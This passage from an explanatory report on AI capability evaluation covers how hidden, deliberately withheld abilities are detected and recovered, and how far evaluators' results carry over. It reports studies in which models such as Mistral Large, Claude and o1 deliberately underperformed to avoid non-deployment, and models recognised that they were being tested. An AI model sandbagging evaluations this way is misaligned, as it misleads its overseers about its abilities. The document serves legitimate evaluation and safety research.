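Le and colleagues ran their own comparison on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90–103% of the hidden ability. (A figure above 100% means the model did better than it had with the password.) Model size made no obvious difference.

They also found that steering can work if it sets the model's internal activity instead of nudging it. Their method compares the activity when the model answers honestly with the activity when it holds back, then sets the part that differs to its honest value. This recovered 94–101% without training. In one small model, the score stayed at the locked level until the activity had moved about 60% of the way to the honest value, then rose sharply, which would explain why a nudge fails.

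The method needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, which these experiments obtained by using the password. A version without the password recovered only about 28% of a hidden ability to answer questions on hazardous subjects. Honest examples from a model prompted to underperform were almost useless for unlocking a password-locked model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also reports recovering ability without changing any weights, in three models of 7–8 billion parameters with four kinds of built-in underperformance.

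The most important result for upper bounds comes from Le and colleagues, who rebuilt a harder lock from *The Elicitation Game* and found that neither their method nor fine-tuning recovered more than 19% of the hidden ability. With the password, the model scored within 4 percentage points of the original, so the ability was still there. An evaluator who didn't know about the password might have concluded from the failed fine-tuning that the model was incapable.

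Scoring only a model's choice of answer letter can overstate how much ability a method recovers. Le and colleagues tested the steering method on the copy of the harder lock that the *Elicitation Game* researchers had released. It seemed to recover 89% of the ability when they looked only at the letter the model chose. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and they put real recovery at 35%.

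### How much the result depends on the training run

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested still larger models. They prompted the models to underperform instead of locking them. The table gives MMLU scores, with the spread over five runs. The last column shows the scores for their own method, which finds the parts of the model whose activity becomes less connected when it holds back, and trains only those parts.

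| Model | Told to underperform | Random noise added to the weights | Light fine-tuning | Training selected parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% ± 2.8 | 64.9% ± 5.2 | 71.4% ± 2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% ± 7.8 | 57.1% ± 10.9 | 70.3% ± 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% ± 8.2 | 60.1% ± 6.4 | 63.7% ± 4.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% ± 19.3 | 74.5% ± 11.6 | 76.8% ± 1.6 |

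Fine-tuning raised every score, but the gains varied widely between runs. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B, which adjusts all the weights, averaged 63.6% with a spread of 19.3 points, so a single run could easily have scored in the forties or the eighties. An evaluator who wants the maximum should train several times, keep the best result, and check it on fresh questions.

Niyigaba and colleagues found that, surprisingly, putting five worked examples in the prompt worked better than full fine-tuning on two ordinary password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*. The examples brought the models' scores to 58% and 51%, while fine-tuning brought them to only 28% and 18%. Le and colleagues had recovered 94–99% of the hidden ability in released models of the same kind by steering, so the ability wasn't hard to recover.

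The choice of demonstrations may explain this. Niyigaba and colleagues took theirs from MMLU and used as few as four in some comparisons. Greenblatt and Roger needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions and found that demonstrations from outside the locked subject helped little. Either way, a report that a model still failed after fine-tuning is much less informative if it omits the number of demonstrations, their source and the number of runs.

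### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a method that needs no demonstrations. They reasoned that random damage to an ordinary model should make it worse, but that in a model that is holding back, the damage may disrupt the holding back before it ruins the ability. They added noise to the weights at 100 strengths, repeated this five times, and took the best score. Their measure is the improvement ratio,

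φ = m / b,

where m is the best score with noise and b is the score without it.

The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for ordinary models and between 1.18 and 10.29 for models that were holding back. A simple classifier that used only this ratio told the two groups apart with 96.2% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

The ratio depends heavily on the starting score, so its size is hard to interpret. A model can improve more than tenfold from a score of 8% but can't double a score of 60%. The highest ratio, 10.29, therefore doesn't mean that noise recovered the most ability in that case.

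Later results were much weaker. Noise recovered between 0 and 3% of the hidden ability in the eleven locked models that Le and colleagues tested. Niyigaba and colleagues found that it helped three of the four larger models in their comparison and slightly hurt GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the models Tice and colleagues tested were underperforming because a prompt told them to, so noise may have raised their scores by making them worse at following that instruction. But this can't fully explain the gains, because the two password-locked models in the same study also improved, by factors of three and five.

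If a model's score jumps when an evaluator adds noise, the cause is well worth investigating, but the evaluator learns little if the score doesn't jump.

### An audit with false alarms

In all these experiments, the people trying to recover the ability knew that the model was hiding something, which a real evaluator doesn't know. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a more realistic test at AISI, with partners from Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were underperforming, and on what.

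Two of the models underperformed, Cedar on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless but looked odd. Baobab used too many double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model that appeared to be a larger one.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours, when they were also allowed to train the models. The table shows the probability they assigned to each model underperforming.

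| Model | Truth | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Before training, the auditors caught Oak, one of the two underperforming models, but raised false alarms about all three harmless ones. They missed the other underperforming model, Cedar, and wrote that it was the only model anyone should deploy. After training, they caught Cedar but missed Oak, and still raised two false alarms. They classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

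Five models are far too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, and the rules rewarded the auditors for giving extreme probabilities. The same organisers had run an easier practice game with less cunning opponents, in which the auditors caught one of two underperforming models and raised no false alarms.

The prompting results misled the auditors most. The auditors expected a model that was holding back to improve more than others when they found the right prompt, but Cedar improved less than some harmless models. Probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, flagged Cedar. However, they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on their results.

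Training worked much better. A single correct example of a task was enough to restore Cedar's performance on it. The auditors ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking challenges, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

A single example sometimes helped harmless models too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on hard science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it. Many ordinary models unintentionally score below their ability, so a rise in the score doesn't distinguish them from a model that is deliberately holding back.

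The reason for the lower score hardly matters to someone who wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score is the better lower bound either way. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus on removing underperformance by training the model on the task itself, which they found easier than detecting underperformance. Detection still matters for finding out whether a model is trying to mislead its testers.

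Training on *other* tasks was much less useful. It restored Cedar's performance but did almost nothing for Oak, which held back on only one kind of task, much like Clymer's example of a model that withholds only its ability to collude. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't raise any model's scores either, although it had worked in some earlier studies. Clymer had warned that this helpful-only training might miss narrow sandbagging, but here it missed Cedar's broad underperformance too.

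### What built-in underperformance can tell an evaluator

Researchers deliberately made nearly all of these models underperform, and a model that held back for its own reasons might behave differently. It might be easier to catch if it had to reason about when and how to fail, perhaps in writing, or harder to catch if it adapted to the evaluator's methods. Greenblatt and Roger also note that their models' hidden abilities may have been unusually easy to bring out because they had trained the models to be good at those tasks.

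Clymer has a reasonable reply to this worry. The test models don't have to match the real case exactly if they vary enough and there is a sound theory of why the method works on them. For fine-tuning, Hubinger relies on such a theory, which is that training corrects deliberate errors the same way it corrects other errors.

The evidence fits this theory fairly well. Fine-tuning has recovered ability in models that hold back because of a prompt or a password, whether they do so broadly or on only one task. But its failure on the harder lock is a problem for the theory. A longer training run or better examples might have worked there, and the theory would then hold, but an evaluator testing an unknown model wouldn't know how long to train.

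The test models give AI evaluators a success rate on known cases, which the earlier ecologist had but they had lacked. Le and colleagues recovered at least 90% of the ability in all eleven models. By the formula for repeated results, the failure rate could still be as high as 24%. If an evaluator thought there was a 50% chance that a model had some dangerous ability, and a search with a 24% failure rate found nothing, the probability would fall to about 19%.

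That is useful evidence, but it is far from a safe upper bound. All eleven models also have the same kind of lock, so they clearly aren't a fair sample of the models that might hide something, which the bound would require. She would have much the same problem if she had measured her success rate only on tame newts she had put in the pond herself.

Even with more varied test models, researchers could still check a method only up to the level a model reaches with the password, which may be below that model's true maximum.

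In Oak's case, the password raised the hacking score by 13 points, but training on one example raised it by about 35. By the recovery formula, that is about 270% of the hidden ability, so the score with the password can't have been the highest Oak could reach with a little training. A method that recovers 100% has only matched the best score researchers happened to have seen.

Some gains after training are also weak evidence of hidden ability. In one of the audit's tests, models played tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always responded to the same moves in the same way. After training on a single winning game, most models won nearly every time, because they could repeat the winning moves. Nearly all the tasks in these experiments also have answers that are easy to mark, so the results are weak evidence about open-ended research, where evaluators might have neither good examples nor a reliable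 way to recognise success.

### Models that nobody built to fail

Tice and colleagues also found a case of deliberate underperformance in an unmodified model, Mistral Large. They told the model to do as well as it could on school maths problems, but the files it looked through included a note from its developers warning that they wouldn't deploy it if it did too well. The model then solved only 66.6% of 30 problems, and some of its written reasoning included a plan to give a wrong answer on purpose.

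With noise added, two versions of the model solved all 30 problems and no longer mentioned the note. This was almost certainly not luck. A model that solves two thirds of such problems would solve 30 in a row about five times in a million, so even 500 tries would give it only about a 0.25% chance of a perfect score.

The researchers had adapted this test from one by Alexander Meinke and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 also underperformed. These results show that some ordinary models will fail deliberately when they have a reason to. They don't show how often models do this in real evaluations, which don't usually contain a note like this. In the Mistral experiment, the researchers also made sure the model had read the note.

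In a more recent and more reassuring result, Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an incentive to fail, and the model still answered almost perfectly. However, 52% of the samples contained signs that the model recognized it was being tested.

A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it, just as most students who know they are sitting an exam still try to pass. If GPT-5.5 had answered 98% of the questions correctly, it would have failed in fewer than 4% of the samples with signs of awareness, even if all its mistakes had come in those samples. Awareness of the test would therefore have seldom led to failure, if it ever did.

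This awareness makes it harder to generalise from the good result to other tests. A model might do well on a test for sandbagging because it recognises the test, then hold back on a test of something else. A near-perfect score rules out much underperformance on the questions the model was given, but it doesn't rule out underperformance on other questions.

Models' awareness of being tested can also increase quickly. In an experimental training run at OpenAI, the rate of signs that the model recognised a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Such counts are probably too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. As awareness becomes more common, evaluators will find it harder to learn how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

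A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is a more serious problem for tests of propensity than for tests of capability, because an evaluator can train a model on a task without disguising the test.

Evaluators could compare a model's scores on questions where it shows signs of noticing the test with its scores on questions where it doesn't. If it got 60% right in the first group and 90% in the second, they should worry that the lower score understates its ability. But the two groups of questions would have to be equally hard, because difficult questions may also look more like test questions.

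### Scores that look wrong

A score far below chance can reveal ability that a model is hiding. When Niyigaba and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it got 6.5% right. Most of the questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25%. To score so far below that, the model had to identify many of the right answers and avoid them.

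A model's score can be used to estimate how many of the answers it knows. Suppose it knows the answer to a share k of the questions but always avoids giving it, and guesses on the rest with a one-in-four chance of being right. Its score will be (1 − k)/4, so a score of 6.5% gives a k of 74%. If it answered honestly, it would get those 74% right plus a quarter of the others, or about 80.5% in all. After light fine-tuning, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 80.4%.

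The match is partly a coincidence. On MMLU the same model scored 16.5%, which by this method implies an honest score of about 50%, but fine-tuning raised the actual score to 74.5%. Evidently the model didn't avoid every answer it knew. The method gives a rough minimum for the honest score, and no estimate if a model keeps its score at 25% or higher.

Other patterns are less clear-cut. A model might solve hard problems but fail easier ones that need the same skill, or repeatedly score just below a level that would trigger stricter rules. If a developer's larger models have always done better than its smaller ones, and the newest model does worse on one dangerous subject but follows the trend on everything else, its score on that subject is probably too low. The cause could be sandbagging, a refusal, or a bug. The developer could also have left that subject out of the training data, in which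 case the low score would reflect the model's actual ability.

The audit shows how easily honest scores can look suspicious. Baobab scored 49.9% on the hard science questions, which an AI agent reading its transcripts took as a possible sign that the model was aiming for 50%. Yew's scores were normal for its size, but they looked too low because the model appeared larger than it was. An evaluator who compares 50 honest scores with a trend should also expect about one of them to fall more than two standard deviations below it by chance.

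Cedar showed no suspicious pattern, because it underperformed so broadly that it looked like an ordinary weaker model. A developer might still have noticed, since it would know how much computing had gone into the model and roughly what scores to expect, but an outside evaluator often doesn't have those figures. Training Cedar on a correct example of the task and running the test again exposed it, and this is the best response to a doubtful score for both developers and outside evaluators.

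## Whether one evaluator's result holds for other users, later methods and real tasks

Even if an evaluator has thrown out every invalid score and recovered all of the model's hidden abilities, the result still comes from one team, working at one time, on tasks it could safely set. An official who relies on that result is usually worried about other people using the model later for real tasks.

When evaluators get a model to do a task, their result applies only to people with at least their skill, tools and budget, and when they fail, it applies only to people with no more than they had. A developer who wants to say that outsiders can't do something therefore has to show that its own team was stronger.

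### Outside teams in hacking contests

There is a good case that the developer's team is usually stronger. It knows the model best, can remove the refusals, and has more computing power than almost any outsider. But there are far more outsiders, they try different things, and members of a single team tend to miss the same things.

In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) tested whether a crowd would find more AI capabilities than a single team. They work at Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI agents. They had reason to doubt any single team's results because GPT-4o had scored up to 40% on a popular set of hacking problems until they and two co-authors spent five weeks on elicitation and raised the score to 92%.

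In March 2025, two capture-the-flag contests had AI tracks. Competitors in these contests find hidden pieces of text by exploiting flaws in software. AI vs. Humans lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges and a $7,500 prize pool. Cyber Apocalypse had 62 challenges and over 8,000 human teams.

| Agent | Work on the agent | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, from an outside company | About 500 developer hours | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 |
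| Imperturbable, from an individual | 17 developer hours | 19 of 20 | Did not enter |
| Palisade's Claude Code agent | An existing product with a prompt for contests | 19 of 20 | 5 of 62 |
| Palisade's own React&Plan agent | Built for an earlier study | 14 of 20 | 2 of 62 |

Petrov and Volkov used earlier tests of React&Plan to choose the challenges for AI vs. Humans, aiming for AI to solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved nearly all of them. One of the four was Palisade's own Claude Code agent, so the contest doesn't show that outsiders found more capability than the in-house team. The challenges were also too easy to show whether 500 hours of work achieved more than 17.

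Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence for crowdsourcing, since CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. But about two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade hadn't designed its harness for that. Its agents could properly attempt only about 21 challenges. If all five successes were among those, the success rate was about 24%, not far below CAI's 32% over the whole contest. The harness's limitation could therefore account for most of the difference.

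A team that specialises in this work had entered a harness unsuitable for most of the tasks. Such a mistake is easy to fix once noticed, but anyone who took 5 out of 62 as the limit of AI agents at the time would have underestimated that limit by a factor of at least four.

The contests compared whole agents, so they don't show how much of CAI's lead came from its harness rather than its choice of model. The pool of entrants was also small. Palisade invited nine companies that build automated hacking tools, and none accepted, although CAI's makers volunteered. Petrov and Volkov suspect that such companies have little need to prove themselves in public. A criminal group would have even less reason to enter. A contest is a cheap way to raise a lower bound, but if every entrant fails, someone who didn't enter might still have succeeded.

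Even without a contest to prompt them, third parties have reportedly used better harnesses to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release testing had measured, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### OpenAI's worst case for its open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose who modifies it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that tests of such a model should cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make. Before releasing these two models in August 2025, OpenAI itself tried to make the most dangerous version of the larger one.

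Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether an adversary could bring gpt-oss-120b to the High level in OpenAI's framework. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers assumed the adversary had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

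| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | No version of gpt-oss beat o3 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, the best rival open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | No human results |

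OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained model didn't reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models, and OpenAI went ahead.

The absolute part of the case can be set out like this:

1. No adversary with the stated means would train gpt-oss much better than OpenAI did.
2. OpenAI's trained version is, on the whole, no more capable than o3.
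3. The capabilities of o3 are below High.
4. So an adversary with the stated means could not bring gpt-oss to High.

The first step is more believable than it would be for most evaluators, because OpenAI used the same training system it uses for its reasoning models. OpenAI is in effect acting as Clymer's stand-in adversary, with one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world. Wallace and colleagues still list reasons they may have fallen short of the maximum, including small training sets and a simple harness.

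The third step depends on OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was below High. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, reports that OpenAI had measured o3 above the expert level on three of four biology tests. The judgment therefore relied heavily on the fourth, which asks models to find errors in laboratory procedures. If the judgment was wrong, the comparison with o3 does not show that gpt-oss is below High.

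Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival open-weight models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so the rivals could have scored higher than they did. This biases the comparison toward caution, because it makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step beyond existing models than it was.

METR made 17 recommendations before the release, and OpenAI adopted nine. The changes included better training data for the test on laboratory errors and a clearer description of the adversary. But OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR about adversaries with more resources. METR gives the example of a biology company that retrains the model extensively for legitimate purposes and then publishes the new weights. A malicious user could use that version without the company's skills or money, so an adversary's budget doesn't fully determine what the adversary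 can use.

METR also asked what results would have counted as High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment. It later said that it had registered thresholds internally, but it didn't disclose them. An outsider can see that the model scored below o3 but can't check how far either model was from the High threshold.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thinks OpenAI had roughly the right rule, provided it would have held the model back if the answers had been different. The rule has an absolute limit at High and a relative limit that the release shouldn't make matters substantially worse. The comparison with rivals is a separate worry, because the relative limit rises whenever a less careful company publishes a stronger model. If every developer allowed itself to beat the best open model by three points on some test, ten releases could add 30 points without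 anyone having taken a large step. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning. Only the absolute limit prevents this, and OpenAI hasn't published it.

### How much an outsider can do with $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested what an adversary could do with much less money than the one OpenAI imagined. They limited themselves to eight hours on a single high-end graphics chip, a rental costing less than $36, and used no stronger model or outside knowledge. Within these limits, they improved an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model, by more than 40% on a set of hacking problems from a contest for high-school students.

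The 40% improvement is relative, so it raises the agent's success rate from 58% to about 81%. Part of that gain comes from retrying, because the 58% was measured with a single attempt at each problem, while the best improved results allowed several. Retrying helps only when a failed attempt leaves the target unchanged, as with a private copy of a program but not with a live website that locks out anyone who guesses too many passwords. Wei and colleagues want evaluators to assess the two situations separately.

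Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI spent far more, yet their hacking training barely changed gpt-oss's scores, and none of the other methods they tried added more than four percentage points. However, gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent, and most of its failures came from general faults, such as giving up too early, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder was an older model on an easier test, which left an outsider more room to improve its score. How much an outsider can add depends on how much of the model's capability the developer has already drawn out, so an evaluator can't measure the possible improvement for one model and apply it to another.

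A developer with a large budget should be able to try anything that costs $36, but it may not do so. Wei and colleagues looked at five inexpensive ways to improve a hacking agent and checked how many of them seven earlier evaluations had varied, including tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and American governments. None had varied more than two, and one had varied none. A large budget supports an upper bound on what people with less money can do only if the evaluators spend some of it on the methods those people would use.

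### Gains from methods that come later

Even a team that gets more out of a model than any outsider can is limited to the methods available today. Evaluators usually allow for later methods by adding a safety margin. Davidson, Denain and colleagues offered a way to think about the size of this margin in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They studied "post-training enhancements", such as tools, prompts, harnesses and small amounts of fine-tuning.

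Different enhancements help with different tests, and five points on a maths test may mean more or less than five points on a quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted every improvement into training compute, the amount of computing used to create a model. Take a model trained with compute C, add the enhancement, and note the new score. Then estimate C′, the compute that would have produced a model with that score *without* the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is

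CEG = C′ / C.

One example is Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. With the tools, it beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. A model without tools would therefore need more than 20 times Toolformer's training compute to match it on these tests. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training.

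The figure applies only to those tests. On ordinary question answering, Toolformer beat a model with about seven times its compute, which shows only that the gain was more than sevenfold. Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above fivefold on some test, and many were above 20-fold, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other people's papers instead of running experiments, and had little confidence in any single figure.

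These numbers are out of date. Developers now build tools and step-by-step reasoning into the models they sell, so adding them again can't multiply a current model's abilities by 20. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeated the finding of a typical fivefold gain for under 1% of the cost, but it took that figure from the same survey, not from a new measurement.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the calculation to a later method, training a model to reason at length before answering. It estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much training compute to match o1, an early OpenAI model trained this way, on three tests of science and maths.

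For a safety margin, the rate of improvement matters more than any single gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a "purported" rate of threefold a year from post-training enhancements. If that rate were right and steady, a margin equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute would last about 18 months (3^1.46 ≈ 5). The same margin in test points would depend on how scores rise with compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, a fivefold gain would correspond to about 7 points and a twentyfold gain to about 13.

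This calculation is not a reliable forecast. The evidence for the rate is weak, and a gain can depend on the size of the model, so a multiplier measured on a small model may be wrong for a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies improvements in training methods, treats the gain as a function of compute for this reason.

Later models can also improve earlier ones directly. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes tests in which AI models built harnesses for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights stayed the same. GPT-5.4-mini improved somewhat with harnesses it built for itself, but the large improvements came from harnesses that stronger models had built. Some of the best harnesses worked by turning regularities in the test into fixed rules, so part of the gain may not carry over to other work. Still, an evaluator who tested GPT-5.4-mini before the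 stronger models existed could not have used their help, however large the budget, so the score from that test is now out of date.

Companies have been vague about how they allow for all this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one provider 25% for its account of post-training enhancements. The provider had written that "we incorporate this uncertainty into our assessments", but did not specify the size of its margin. It also got 0% for failing to specify in its framework how often it would repeat its evaluations as effective computing power grew.

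### Models that can be withdrawn and models that cannot

How much margin a developer needs depends on whether it can restrict or withdraw a model after release. Clymer's plan of regular retesting works for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can still do either. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) describe a recent example in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the safeguards, and the models returned about three weeks after Anthropic had disabled them.

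OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss, since nobody can recall published weights. At the purported threefold yearly rate, a developer that retests a hosted model every six months needs a margin equivalent to about 1.7 times the compute (the square root of 3) to cover new methods between tests. For weights that people will use for five years, the margin would have to be equivalent to 243 times the compute (3 to the power 5), which is more than any developer keeps.

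The figure for published weights probably overstates the harm, because better open models will very likely exist within five years and a malicious user would choose one of those instead. OpenAI's comparison with rival models relies on the same reasoning. This argument suggests that the release makes little difference, but it doesn't bound what the old model can do.

If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the developer loses this advantage, and the thief is likely to be more skilled than the average downloader.

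Riegler and colleagues think providers should disclose the conditions behind every capability result and present it as a lower bound, because someone else may elicit more from the model. A provider that controls access should keep monitoring how people use the model, while one that will have no control after release should do the elicitation beforehand. They also want independent groups to have the money and access to run tests the provider can't.

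One of their experiments shows why the conditions need to include the harness. A very small model, inside a pipeline of conventional security software, found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a program. Without the hand-built parts of the pipeline, the model identified only two of the nine flawed lines and could not trigger any of the flaws. The researchers had refined the pipeline on those same nine flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other programs. It is still a lower bound on what someone can do with the model, but only if they also have the pipeline.

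Riegler and colleagues regard restricting access to a model as insufficient by itself, but they admit that the uncertainty is also the best argument for doing it. If a provider can't tell what others will get out of a model, withholding it is a reasonable precaution.

Their proposal would make the reporting of results more honest and would take very little effort. An official who learns that a model reached at least 30% with a given harness and budget would still have the harder task of estimating what a better-equipped group could reach. But the official could use the disclosed conditions to check whether the group in question is better equipped, which a bare score doesn't allow.

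### Novices in a biology laboratory

All the results so far come from tests on computers, which are fairly close to real hacking but not to real biology, because somebody has to do the biology by hand. A model that answers questions well may not make that person much better at the work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.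 The people judging the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the most common success of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, although the one for growing cells comes close. The models helped more with partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead at 21 of them.

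Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they hadn't planned to do. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The probability that it helped at all was about 86%.

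For the three central tasks together, the estimated multiplier was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. With the internet alone, 6.6% of novices succeeded, so about 66 of 1,000 similar novices would finish without the models and 87 with them. The interval for the second number is 45 to 155, and it would be wider if it included the uncertainty in the 6.6%. The upper end gives little reassurance to someone worried about any increase in the number of capable people.

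The trial was also too small, given how low the success rates turned out to be. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the much lower actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a null result was the most likely outcome even if the models did double the odds.

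### Why written tests did not settle the matter

Before the trial, leading models already outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Those scores may well have been valid, but they did not measure how well the models could help a novice with an experiment. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A novice whose experiment is failing may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer.

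The participants' records fit this explanation. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong pieces of DNA for a task that required choosing them. Participants who used the models requested the right materials no more often than those who didn't. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Participants with access to the models also came to see them as less useful over the weeks.

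Weak elicitation may explain some of the shortfall. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, yet 40% of the people with access never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues think that written tests may exaggerate how much a model helps an untrained novice, while their trial understates how much it would help a practised one.

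This affects the OpenAI study too, since its biology results came from written tests. If such tests cover the skills that matter and are easier than helping a novice in a laboratory, a model's failure is better evidence that a danger is absent than a pass is that it exists. The same applies to AISI's undefended cyber ranges.

Hacking tests can err the other way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a model may fail at something a human could easily handle. A test in which the model works alone counts this as a failure, but a real attacker would fix the problem and let the model continue. In OpenAI's simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Those scores are evidence of what the models can do alone, but much weaker evidence of what they can do for a skilled attacker who can supply the hints himself.

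The trial can't bound what later models will do for novices, because its participants began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 meets CB-1, the company's threshold for known weapons, but this doesn't contradict the trial because that model was released a year later.

The trial also doesn't bound what the same models could do for experts, who weren't in it. An expert can ask precise questions and discard bad answers. Hong and colleagues cite other work in which AI systems did help trained researchers, and they warn against using their result to estimate the worst case or what people could do with harnesses and tools built on top of the models.

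The trial was in some ways easier than a real project, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't require anyone to combine the steps. A participant who succeeded at every task would still have been some way from being able to complete the whole project alone.

### When a result carries over

For a failure to count against other people, the evaluators need to have matched or exceeded them in several respects, and strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another:

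- **Skill.** The comparison is with the best of the people in question, including whatever improved versions they can get from others. OpenAI's adversary could download the biology company's model.
- **Budget.** This covers attempts and working time as well as computing. Someone who can make hundreds of attempts on a private copy is outside a bound based on a dozen.
- **Access.** Evaluators who could only write prompts can't speak for people who hold the weights.
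- **Tasks.** The test has to be no harder than the real task and has to require the same skills. If people will work alongside the model, the evaluators should test the two together.
- **Date.** The claim should lapse after a fixed period, or sooner if a new model or method appears that the evaluators couldn't have used.

An evaluator's success shows what other users could do on a real task only if they have at least as much skill, budget and access as the evaluator, and the test was at least as hard as the real task. The resulting lower bound stays valid as long as people can still use the same model with the same tools and the targets haven't improved their defences.

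The biology trial supports a narrowly worded claim of this kind. For people with almost no laboratory experience and four hours of training, eight weeks of access to the general-purpose models of mid-2025 probably didn't multiply the chance of success at a typical task by more than about 2.6. The claim would have needed an early expiry date, because OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the participants had finished.
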